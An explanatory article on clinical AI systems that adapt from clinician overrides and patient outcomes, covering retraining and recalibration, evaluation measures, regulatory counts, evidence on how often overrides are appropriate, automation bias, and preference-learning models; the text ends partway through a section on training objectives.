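# Clinical AI that learns from clinician overrides and patient outcomes: how it adapts and how it can go wrong

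## What an adaptive clinical system is and what it learns from

A clinical AI system is a program that takes data about a patient and returns something a clinician can act on, such as a risk score, a suspected diagnosis, a suggested dose or a draft letter. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues found in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (2025) that 71% of American hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic health record in 2024, and that they most often used it to estimate how inpatients would fare. Generative AI, which writes text, was in use at 31.5% of hospitals that year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*.

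Developers usually train a clinical AI system on past records, test it and release it in a fixed form. A locked system gives the same output for the same input until someone releases a new version. An adaptive system changes its behaviour after deployment because of data from its own use, either continuously or in scheduled updates. A product can fit both definitions. If developers release a new version each year, retrained on data from that year's patients, the product is locked between releases but adapts from one release to the next.

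The most important signals from everyday use are overrides and outcome labels. An override occurs when a clinician rejects or modifies a recommendation. An outcome label is a recorded patient result, such as a death, an admission, or a laboratory value, that developers train the model to predict or improve.

### One recommendation, from patient to update

In an invented case, a 68-year-old woman is in hospital with pneumonia. At two in the morning, the system reads her pulse, blood pressure, temperature and latest blood results and estimates a 24% chance that she will need intensive care within a day. The hospital has set the alert threshold at 20%, so the doctor on call gets a warning, with a recommendation to take blood cultures and switch to a broader antibiotic.

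The doctor examines the patient, orders the cultures and keeps her on the old antibiotic. The software logs a partial override, with or without a reason. Two days later the patient is better and has not been admitted to intensive care. The database now holds a row with her readings, the advice, the doctor's response, the treatment she received and the result.

Later, a data team or an automatic process uses that row and thousands like it to change the system. The override may shift future advice towards narrower antibiotics for patients like her, and the outcome may lower the risk estimate. The system then gives different advice for the next patient with the same readings, and that patient's doctor's response becomes data for the next update. Nobody can tell from the row whether the first patient would have deteriorated if the alert had never fired.

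The task affects both how long the feedback loop takes and how much harm a bad update can do in the meantime. Lee and Lee (2020), in *Applications of continual learning machine learning in clinical practice*, compared diagnosis, prediction and treatment. In diagnosis from images, specialists grade each new image against a reference standard, and their grades update the model. Grading is slow, but the model's mistakes while it learns do not directly affect patients. Prediction needs no graders, but the labels take time to arrive. A model that predicts death within three months gets its labels after three months. A model that chooses treatments also has to wait for outcomes, and by then it has already influenced the outcomes it will learn from. Lee and Lee add that such a model leaves no separate data for checking its safety.

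### Scheduled retraining and online updating

When developers update a clinical model at all, they usually do so on a schedule or when an opportunity arises. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes how widely the frequency varies. About 13 years passed between the first and second versions of EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of death from heart surgery. The developers of QRISK, a British score for heart attack and stroke, update it yearly. The most frequent updating occurs in what Jenkins and colleagues call a dynamic model, which re-estimates its coefficients as new patients' data arrive. Two people with identical characteristics can then get different risk estimates because they saw the doctor in different months.

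In scheduled retraining, the manufacturer collects new data, often at the hospitals that use the product, then retrains the model, evaluates it again, obtains approval and releases a new version. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) describes this sequence for imaging software. A major practical advantage is that each version is fixed, so it can be tested. Online updating loses this advantage. Jenkins and colleagues point out that if a model changes with every patient, each version can be validated only on the next patient, so they propose validating the updating system as a whole. They also describe a compromise in which a hospital monitors a model continuously but changes it only when the monitoring shows a need.

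Online updating can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new data overwrite what a model learned from old data and performance can drop abruptly. Retraining from scratch on all the data avoids this, but Lee and Lee note that it takes a lot of computing and that consent rules may make the old records unavailable.

### How a model learns, and how to score it

In supervised learning, the developer gives the program records of past patients along with the correct answers. The program makes a prediction for each patient, measures its error and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce that error. An update repeats this process with records from newer patients.

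In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards rather than from examples labeled with the correct answer. It works with states (the patient's condition at a given hour), actions (such as a dose) and rewards (perhaps +1 for survival and −1 for death). The program searches for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state, with the highest expected total reward over the whole course of treatment. This suits sequential decisions, where a dose at noon changes the options at six. Trial and error on sick people is hard to defend, so researchers mostly learn policies from old records.

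People commonly use four measures to judge whether an update helped. The table below uses invented data for a model that assigns each of 1,000 inpatients one of three scores.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Deteriorated | Did not | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 20 | 780 | 2.5% |
| 20% | 150 | 15 | 135 | 10% |
| 60% | 50 | 15 | 35 | 30% |

If the alert fires at 20% or above, it fires for 30 of the 50 patients who deteriorated. This share, 60%, is its sensitivity. It does not fire for 780 of the 950 patients who did not deteriorate, and this share, 82%, is its specificity.

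The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. This model's AUC is about 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. It is poor here because every predicted risk is double the observed rate, so the model predicts 100 deteriorations where 50 occurred. The AUC does not reflect this error because it depends only on the order of the scores. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of the harm. A model with an excellent AUC of 0.9 adds ten percentage points to every low risk, so a patient whose true risk is 0.1% is given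 a risk of 10.1% and crosses the 10% threshold for treatment. A well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.78 would have kept that patient's predicted risk below the threshold. Of the 56 models in the review, all in clinical use, only 18 were checked for calibration during development.

### What an update can change

The smallest change is to the alert threshold. A ward whose nurses dismiss most warnings might raise it from 20% to 60%. In the table, this change cuts alerts from 200 to 50 and raises specificity to 96%, but halves sensitivity to 30%. Each patient's computed risk does not change. *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* (2026) classifies such adjustments as adaptation without retraining, along with clinicians' corrections to a model's inputs or outputs. The frameworks it proposes for them are conceptual.

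Recalibration changes the predicted risks but, in its simple forms, keeps their order. The model in the table needs every risk halved. If a hospital halves the risks but leaves the alert threshold at 20%, the middle group, now at 10%, no longer triggers the alert, and sensitivity unintentionally drops from 60% to 30%. One recalibrated model in use is LACE+, which predicts readmission and was developed from Ontario hospital data. Vanderbilt University Medical Center runs a version calibrated to its own patients, as Davis, Walsh and Matheny report in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022).

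Retraining goes further, because new weights can change which of two patients ranks higher. A recent example is Fibresolve, a marketed device that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, without an invasive procedure. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports that the device's makers retrained it and had to meet the original version's sensitivity and specificity targets on patients who were not in the training data. The software was locked before the update, and the change came as one tested release.

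Updating a treatment policy is different because its output is a prescribed treatment. The usual example is sepsis, where a policy chooses doses of fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* describes how researchers can learn such a policy from MIMIC-IV, a database of past hospital patients, while clinicians watch for unsafe recommendations. After deployment, developers could in principle use clinicians' corrections to revise the rewards the policy is trained to maximize, but this is still at the research stage.

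Developers can adapt a language model without changing its weights by rewriting the instructions it receives with every request or by adding to a memory of stored notes that it consults. For example, if doctors keep inserting the patient's kidney function into discharge letters drafted by an assistant, the hospital can add a line to the assistant's instructions. The software can also store one cardiologist's preferred order of headings for her next letter. *A scoping review of AI/ML algorithm updating practices for model continuity* (Otokiti, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists other methods, including document retrieval, fine-tuning (further training of the weights) and reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback. Developers can also use an AI judge, a model that grades another system's output against written criteria, to choose the update. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical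 AI* (2026) examines that practice and describes its own evidence base as young, since 19 of its 66 references are preprints.

### Why anyone wants a system to change

Models age. Patients, treatments and record-keeping change after the training data end, and predicted risks part company with observed rates.

Hospitals also differ from one another, and a model retrained for one can get worse at another. In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained models to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays from three American hospitals, then tested each model at the other two. The model from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland had an AUC of 0.835 there but only 0.645 at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Further training on 5,000 Boston cases raised its AUC to 0.883 in Boston but lowered it to 0.691 at the NIH. Across all six pairings,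 AUC rose by an average of 0.075 at the new site and fell by an average of 0.176 at the old one.

The experiment used research models and public datasets, and Wu and colleagues fine-tuned only on the new site's images. Including the old images might have limited the loss. Even so, the results give reasonable support for using local versions rather than fine-tuning a single shared model on data from whichever hospital sent it last.

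An update can also achieve very little. *Predicting tigecycline-related adverse events in infected patients* rebuilt its model of liver injury from the antibiotic tigecycline using pooled data from earlier and more recent patients. It found no significant difference in performance (p = 0.243) but still adopted the new version.

### How many deployed systems update

The firmest figures are for products authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Wu and colleagues traced 416 AI devices through approvals up to July 2023. Of these, 101 had at least one reported update, but only six had reports of retraining on new data. The most common change was an added task. For example, a wrist fracture detector was extended to ankles and elbows.

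Later counts mostly measure whether manufacturers have permission to change their devices. A predetermined change control plan, authorised in advance, lets a manufacturer make specified changes without a new submission to the FDA. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA otherwise generally requires one. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. The first count averages about 265 devices a year, so the shares may differ partly because of which devices the second count included. In both counts, more than four in five devices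 lack a plan, and a manufacturer that has one may never have used it.

The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries with decisions up to June 2026. This may overstate the number of distinct products, because successive versions of a product can appear as separate entries, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) still describes most current AI devices as fixed algorithms.

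Counts of marketed devices leave out the models that hospitals build themselves, which half of the hospitals with predictive AI used in 2024. The best figure for models in clinical use generally comes from Saelmans and colleagues, who found that developers had updated seven of 56 (13%). Four of the updates were recalibrations, two removed predictors, and the publication on the seventh gave no method. The researchers searched only published work, up to January 2024, so they would have missed unpublished in-house updates. Otokiti and colleagues read 390 papers from 2020 and 2021 on clinical models and found that only 9% mentioned any plan or method for updating.

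Chang and colleagues found that 79% of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated or monitored at least some of it after installation, and 58% did so for all or most of it. Acting on the results is harder. Four in five of these hospitals used models from the company that supplies their health record, and Davis and colleagues warn that licences for proprietary models may forbid local recalibration or retraining. If so, the hospital must wait for the owner to update the model. Some owners do this promptly. The American College of Surgeons, for example, updates its surgical risk models twice a year.

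Systems that learn from clinicians' corrections during use are much rarer. *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* narrowed 3,012 papers to 15 experimental studies in which a human expert modified the model's variables. One covers CLARUS, a prototype that lets a user edit the network of relations representing a patient and then retrain the model on the edited version. Its developers used a synthetic dataset and protein data on kidney cancer.

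## What a clinician's override says and does not say

When the doctor in the pneumonia case kept her patient on the old antibiotic, the software logged a partial override. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) treat such a record as an expert's label, whereas research on decision support has mostly treated it as a sign of failure. In their account, a clinician who weighs a recommendation against what she knows and then does something else is labeling her action as better for this patient than the recommended one. Developers of language models collect such comparisons from annotators, while clinics produce them during routine work. Singh and his co-authors work at Altitude, which has a clinical AI platform in use, so they have a commercial interest in the argument. Their framework is a proposal, and they have not yet reported any validation of it.

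The argument holds only if the clinician considered the advice, had the relevant information, was competent to judge, was free to follow the advice, and chose for the patient's benefit. The log entry can look the same even if one of these conditions fails.

### How often clinicians override, and how often reviewers agree

Most of the evidence concerns medication alerts, which are pop-up warnings triggered by fixed rules when a prescription conflicts with a patient's allergies, other drugs, age or kidney function. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Part of that spread comes from what each study counted. The 46.2% figure covers six types of alert at a large teaching hospital, where clinicians overrode 73.3% of the allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug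 alerts. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital override 69% of 199 alerts.

A high override rate does not show whether the clinician or the system was wrong. To find out, researchers had pharmacists or doctors reread the charts and compare the overrides with written criteria based on guidelines and clinical experience. The table gives some of the results Poly and colleagues collected.

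| Alert | Setting | Share of alerts overridden | Share of reviewed overrides found appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | Inpatients | 51.9% | 98.0% |
| Drug allergy | Inpatients | 81.9% | 96.5% |
| Drug interaction | Inpatients | 68.2% | 62.0% |
| Drug interaction | Intensive care | 91.9% | 82.0% |
| Kidney function | Intensive care | 97.1% | 87.5% |
| Kidney function | Outpatients | 78.2% | 29.4% |
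| Older patients | Intensive care | 2.3% | 14.3% |

The override rate is a poor guide to whether the overrides were right. Intensive-care clinicians overrode nearly every kidney alert, and reviewers mostly agreed with them because about half of the overridden alerts concerned electrolytes such as potassium and had little clinical importance. Outpatient doctors overrode fewer kidney alerts, but reviewers disagreed with most of those overrides.

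The intensive-care rows come from six units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, studied between July 2016 and April 2017. Two pharmacists reviewed 2,448 overridden alerts and judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. When the patient had received the drug after the override, reviewers who did not know the pharmacists' verdict looked for injuries it might have caused. They found 16.5 injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. This is good evidence that inappropriate overrides carry risk, but it comes from one hospital and cannot establish cause. The reviewers classed 52 of the 56 injuries as only possibly due to the drug.

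*Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose‑Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018) examined warnings about high doses in adult intensive care at a single centre. Poly and colleagues report that clinicians there overrode 93% of the warnings, that reviewers judged 88.8% of the overrides appropriate, and that adverse drug events were again more common after inappropriate overrides.

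For a learning system, these are error rates in the training labels. A developer who treated every reviewed override as correct would be wrong about one time in five in the Boston units and seven times in ten with the outpatient kidney alerts. The reviewers' verdicts are imperfect too. The reviewers agreed closely with each other, but they applied shared criteria that could accept a stated reason such as "will monitor" as grounds for an override, though the monitoring may never have happened.

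### Where the assumptions hold and where they break

An override reflects a clinician's judgment only if the clinician considered the alert. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reviewed the records behind 382 alerts and found that only 7.3% of the alerts were clinically relevant. The researchers chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share may be higher for alerts in general. Still, doctors who see mostly irrelevant warnings have reason to stop reading them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* describes one explanation, cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive too much information and have too little time for it. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a shift from deliberate thinking to quick rules of thumb. It cites a study of British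 hospitals in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more than those who got fewer than 10. That study relied partly on self-report and could not separate cause from effect.

A doctor who dismisses an alert by reflex may well be right, since most of the alerts were irrelevant. But her dismissal reflects her experience with alerts in general and gives no information about this patient.

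Clinicians often know things that the software doesn't. In the Boston units, 99 of the overridden allergy warnings were about acetaminophen (paracetamol). Only ten were based on a recorded allergy to acetaminophen alone. The rest were based on allergies to combination products, such as acetaminophen with oxycodone, where the other ingredient could have caused the reaction. In other cases, a doctor was replacing one anticoagulant with another, and the software still counted the old one as active. These overrides are valuable because they reveal faults in the data, but a model that learned from them to disregard acetaminophen allergies or doubled anticoagulants would be dangerous.

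The gap in information also exists for AI advice. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), 24 intensive-care clinicians treated recorded sepsis cases, mostly with AI recommendations on screen. Eleven said a useful next step would be to gather information at the bedside that the AI did not have, for example by raising the patient's legs to see how the circulation responds or by doing an ultrasound scan. One said that if the AI disagreed with him about fluids, he would walk into the room, do those tests and decide from the results.

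Clinicians differ in competence and in how many overrides they contribute. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, the source of the outpatient kidney figures above, 40 of the 584 prescribers who triggered kidney alerts accounted for almost half of those alerts. These 40 overrode 90.5% of their alerts, compared with an average of 70% among the others. A system that gives every response equal weight would learn kidney dosing largely from these few people. But frequent overriding does not by itself prove poor judgment. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined the 62 primary-care providers with the highest override rates for drug-interaction alerts and found that 68.2% of a sample of 496 overrides were appropriate. The hospitals had already screened out many unimportant warnings. Among the inappropriate overrides, the most common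 reported risk was a sharp fall in blood pressure.

Clinicians also cannot always do what they think best. If a clinic requires a cardiologist's approval before anyone starts a heart drug, a doctor who agrees with the advice to start one still has to reject it. Timing can also make agreement look like disagreement. One clinician whom Sivaraman and colleagues observed had no real objection to a recommended vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the fluids failed. Because the AI worked in four-hour steps, a simple log would have recorded a refusal.

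The evidence is thinnest on whether clinicians override for the patient's benefit. Singh and colleagues argue from how American clinics earn money that, under fee-for-service payment, a referral brings in more billable visits and reduces the referring doctor's perceived liability, even if it delays treatment. They do not measure how often this happens. They also doubt that doctors change their practice from one patient to the next according to insurance, and suggest that payment influences practice more slowly, through what an organisation builds and what its staff learn to do. If so, the financial influence would be spread across all of a clinic's overrides and impossible to identify in any single one.

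### Overrides of AI advice

Medication alerts follow fixed and often crude rules, so their override rates may not carry over to AI advice. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* covered 50 studies, only four of which reported override rates, ranging from 12% to 38%. These are well below the rates for medication alerts, but four studies are too few to show that clinicians generally find AI advice easier to accept. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) measures the share of visits in which the tool's last check still returns a red warning, which does not depend on anyone clicking "reject". It tracks this share in a group of visits with AI and a group without, and the second group provides a baseline that an ordinary override log lacks.

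Reader studies can measure how often overrides are correct, because the researchers know the right answer. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear disease from images, saw the AI's diagnosis and could then change their answers. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments. In 395 of those they accepted its diagnosis, and their final answer was correct 95.9% of the time. In the other 104 they rejected it, and their final answer was correct in only 33. If a developer used those 104 answers to retrain the model, 71 of the labels would be wrong. Even professors of otology were right in only 11 of their 26 rejections.

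*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports a milder version of the same problem. In a video test on Barrett's esophagus, a condition that can precede cancer, 15.95% of decisions went against correct AI guidance.

These results should count against treating overrides as ground truth, but they probably understate how useful overrides are on a ward. A reader looking at an image or a video cannot question or examine the patient, and so lacks the private information that justifies many real overrides.

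### Five reasons for the same click

Singh and colleagues accept that overrides differ in meaning and sort them into five types, each of which calls for a different change to the system. Only a judgment override bears directly on the reward model, the learned function that scores how good an action is for a given patient.

| Type | Why the clinician departs from the advice | What to update | Example |
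|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Knows something that the record lacks | The patient data the system uses | The patient admits to not taking his medication |
| Judgment | Has the same information and disagrees | The reward model | An experienced internist refuses a drug because potassium is 5.6 |
| Workflow | Agrees, but lacks time, staff or tools | Nothing; leave the record out | No time for counselling until next week |
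| Protocol | Must follow a local rule | The system's description of the site | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval |
| Capability | Lacks the skill or confidence to act | The estimate of the clinician's skill | A nurse practitioner has never started the drug |

The main example is a 67-year-old with heart failure in primary care. The system recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that guidelines support and that lowers the risk of hospital admission for heart failure by about 26%. Three clinicians receive the same recommendation. Clinician A, an experienced internist, checks the patient's kidney function and potassium and accepts. Clinician B, a nurse practitioner two years out of training, knows the guideline but has never started the drug on his own, so he refers the patient to cardiology. Clinician C, who is also new and accepts 95% of recommendations, accepts this one without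 evaluating it.

A system that treats each response as a vote counts two in favour and one against. It reaches the right conclusion by luck, because only A's response was informative about the drug. B's override reflected his own limits, and C's acceptance provided almost no information. With more clinicians like B, the system can reach the wrong conclusion. If 35 of 50 override because they are unsure how to start the drug, the system counts a majority against it and stops recommending it. Singh and colleagues use the term suppression bias for this loss of correct but difficult recommendations, which happens when many clinicians override them because they cannot carry them out.

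The example works because the authors have stipulated what each clinician was thinking. A real system has to infer the type, and Singh and colleagues propose four clues for it:

- what the clinician did instead, since a changed dose of the same drug suggests context or judgment, while a wholly different pathway suggests protocol or capability;
- whether this clinician keeps overriding in the same area of medicine;
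- what other clinicians do with similar advice;
- any reason the clinician selected from a menu.

The software would combine these into a probability for each type, because a single override can have mixed causes.

Each of these clues can mislead. Singh and colleagues suggest that if 85% of highly rated clinicians accept what one clinician rejects, the rejection more likely reflects capability. But a doctor who noticed something the others missed would produce the same pattern. Stated reasons are sparse and vague. In the Boston units, clinicians gave a reason for only 27.9% of the overridden interaction alerts. The most common was "will monitor", which fits a considered judgment as well as a lack of time. And none of the five types covers dismissing the advice without reading it, which research on alert fatigue suggests is common. A classifier limited to these types would have to treat such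 a dismissal as more meaningful than it was.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Acceptances also enter the training data, and Clinician C shows how they can mislead. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard information that contradicts it. Where this bias is strong, clinicians accept many of the system's mistakes, and an update that treats acceptance as endorsement will reinforce them.

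*Augmentation or erosion?* describes what it calls the clearest experimental estimate, which comes from a reader study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers held up better, but wrong suggestions still cut their share from 82.3% to 45.5%. For readers with moderate experience, the drop was from 81.3% to 24.8%. The researchers simulated the AI and planted the errors, so the size of the effect may not carry over to practice. The study does show that even experts can agree with advice because they were given it.

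Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. False marks cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%, but did not change it for very experienced readers. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered the accuracy of people reading X-rays by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Experience seems to protect people somewhat, but given the mammogram results, it is unsafe to assume that a senior clinician's acceptance of an AI suggestion is an independent judgment.

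Some evidence from real care suggests otherwise. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help. A classifier could tell the two sets of notes apart barely better than chance, and the researchers concluded that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's content. But the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial cannot show how those doctors would have responded to bad advice.

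Clinicians can also agree with an AI's advice without being influenced by it. In a study by Sivaraman and colleagues, clinicians chose the treatment the AI recommended about 42% of the time when they saw the recommendation and 33% of the time when they didn't. On those figures, about three-quarters of the agreement would have happened anyway, though the estimate is rough because the study had only 24 clinicians with four cases each.

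The recommendations came from the AI Clinician, a research system that had used reinforcement learning to learn a sepsis treatment policy from past records. The researchers recorded the clinicians thinking aloud and found four patterns. Seven clinicians ignored the advice in every decision. Three accepted either all of the advice or none of it, depending largely on how confident they already were. Two accepted at least part of it every time. The largest group, twelve clinicians, negotiated by accepting the fluids but not the vasopressor, changing a dose, or delaying part of the plan.

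A log that records only "accept" or "reject" omits most of what the negotiators did. Singh and colleagues consider a modification the most informative response, because it shows that the advice was close and in which direction it should change. To learn from modifications, the software has to store the dose and timing the clinician chose along with those it recommended. Even then, the record would show only what clinicians preferred. Sivaraman and colleagues had chosen cases in which the AI's recommendation differed from usual treatment, and nobody knew which was better for the patient.

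### Filters that learn which alerts to silence

The simplest way to learn from overrides is to predict them. A developer labels past alerts "overridden" or "accepted" and uses supervised learning to train a model on them, along with details of the patient, the drug and the prescriber. The model estimates how likely a new alert is to be overridden, and the software hides the alert if that probability is above a set threshold.

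Hospitals have good reason to want fewer alerts. When Brigham and Women's replaced its own record system with a commercial one and lost years of local tailoring, the number of alerts rose about fivefold. Several groups have turned to machine learning to reduce alerts. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* (Chen, Chokshi and colleagues, 2020) describes a system built into the health record at NYU Langone to cut low-value reminders about shingles vaccination. *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) presents a model for alerts about mismatches between drugs and diagnoses. Filters that learn the habits of individual prescribers have so far been shown only to be feasible at single sites, according to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*.

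The problem is that an override label doesn't show whether the doctor was right to override the alert. Of 1,000 kidney alerts like those in the outpatient study, doctors would override 782. If the reviewed sample is typical, about 230 of those overrides would be appropriate and 552 would not. A filter that predicted every override would hide all 782 alerts. It would score 100% against its labels while removing 552 warnings that doctors should have heeded.

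A perfect filter would hide only the 552 warnings that doctors were already ignoring, which would change no prescriptions and make doctors more likely to read the remaining alerts. A real filter will also hide some alerts that a doctor would have accepted, and their benefit will be lost. Hiding the 552 also means giving up on making them effective, for instance by rewording them or sending them to a pharmacist.

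Clinicians can't respond to a hidden alert, so the filter gets no new data that could correct it. Singh and colleagues describe the same problem for recommendations in general, and warn that override rates will look good while it happens. They propose occasionally showing some of the suppressed recommendations again, comparing the system with guidelines, and monitoring what it has stopped recommending. A hospital can also change the training label to whether reviewers found an override appropriate. This takes far more work, since someone has to read the charts, but duplicate-drug alerts would then be among the first the filter hid, and most of the outpatient kidney alerts would stay.

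## Turning overrides into a model of what clinicians prefer

An alert filter predicts whether a clinician will dismiss a warning. A system could go further by learning what the clinician would rather do and recommending that next time. Preference learning aims to do this by estimating how good different options are from the choices people make between them. Chatbot developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people compare pairs of answers and the program learns to produce the kind they prefer.

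### From choices to scores

Most people find it hard to rate a treatment plan out of 100 and much easier to say which of two plans is better. Statisticians have long worked with choices of this kind. Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, gives food technology, marketing research and sport as the main applications. The standard formula is the Bradley-Terry model, published by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. It gives each option a score, R, and converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

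P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Two options with equal scores are each chosen half the time. An option one point ahead is chosen 73% of the time, and an option two points ahead 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change these percentages. The formula can also be used to calculate the difference in scores from people's choices. If people choose A over B 30% of the time, A's score minus B's is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85.

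In medicine the score of an action depends on the patient, so the reward model, usually a neural network, takes in the patient's data along with the action. For each recorded pair, training uses the model's current scores to calculate the probability of the option the clinician chose. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. It is 0.11 for a choice the model had rated 90% likely and 2.30 for one it had rated 10% likely, so the choices rated least likely change the network most.

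*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the formula and notes that real preferences often violate them:

- anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C;
- a single number captures how good an option is;
- only the difference between two scores affects the choice;
- the identity of the person choosing has no effect.

The second assumption is hard to defend when a drug lengthens life but makes falls more likely. The fourth causes more trouble for learning from overrides. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives the formula by supposing that each person judges both options with some private error and picks the one that looks better. The formula follows if the errors are independent and all come from the same Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped. If most of the clinicians share an error, collecting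 more choices won't cancel it out the way it tends to cancel out independent errors.

### What one response is worth

When a clinician rejects a recommendation and does something else, the two options form a pair in which the clinician's choice is marked as preferred. Singh and colleagues point out that the software has to find that choice among the clinician's later orders for the same patient. If no alternative was recorded, the pair is incomplete because the preferred option is unknown.

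An accepted recommendation also needs an alternative to be compared with. Singh and colleagues use the default, meaning what the clinician would have done without the advice. Because the default never happened, the developer has to estimate it, and a bad estimate produces a false comparison.

A modification carries more information than a rejection. Suppose a system recommends 40 mg of a diuretic and the doctor orders 20 mg. The record contains a preference pair, 20 mg over 40 mg. It also shows that the recommendation was close, because she kept the drug, and that the dose should be lower. If she had rejected the diuretic and ordered a scan, the record would still contain a preference pair, but it wouldn't show how to adjust the recommendation. Neither record would show whether she would have preferred 10 mg.

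Singh and colleagues want to prioritize modifications by capable clinicians. However, their equations have no term for the size or direction of a change, and the researchers leave algorithms that could use this information to future work. A system built from the published equations would learn only that the clinician preferred 20 mg to 40 mg. Using size and direction would also require a measure of distance between actions, which is easy to define for two doses of one drug but much harder for a drug and a referral.

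Singh and colleagues expect plenty of data. They estimate that a clinician with 200 chronically ill patients would respond to 400 to 600 recommendations a week, and that 50 such clinicians would produce 500,000 to 750,000 records in six months, though they describe these figures as illustrative. That many recommendations could make clinicians less vigilant, a problem they only partly address. Each clinician would receive 80 to 120 recommendations a day over a five-day week, and the British nurses in the previous section reported less vigilance at more than 20 alerts a shift. Singh and colleagues want responses to take only one or two clicks, because they consider even ten seconds of structured input intolerable, but quick clicks also make it easier to respond without reading the recommendation.

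### A score for the advice and a score for the clinician

*Active Teacher Selection for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that RLHF developers usually treat all feedback as if it came from one person, even though their annotators and researchers disagree 23% to 37% of the time. In a clinic, this would give a nurse practitioner who has never started a patient on an SGLT2 inhibitor as much say about the drug as an experienced internist.

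Singh and colleagues therefore estimate a capability for each clinician, from 0 to 1, separately for each area of medicine, and let it change over time. They turn it into a capability weight, β (beta):

β = b0 + b1 × capability

Both constants are positive. The baseline b0 gives even the least capable clinician some influence, and b1 sets how much more a capable one gets. The formula for a response then becomes:

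P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × d))

Here d is the reward difference, the score of the recommended action minus the score of the default. β is the inverse temperature, which controls how consistently a clinician picks the better option. If the recommendation is one point better, a clinician with a β of 0.5 accepts it 62% of the time and one with a β of 3 accepts it 95% of the time. As β approaches zero, the acceptance rate approaches 50%.

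The framework trains two models on the same responses. The reward model learns how good each action is, and the capability model learns how well each clinician judges. Each has its own objective, which the paper calls a loss:

- reward: the sum of β × ln P(response) over all responses, with capabilities held fixed;
- capability: the sum of ln P(response) over all responses, with the reward model held fixed.

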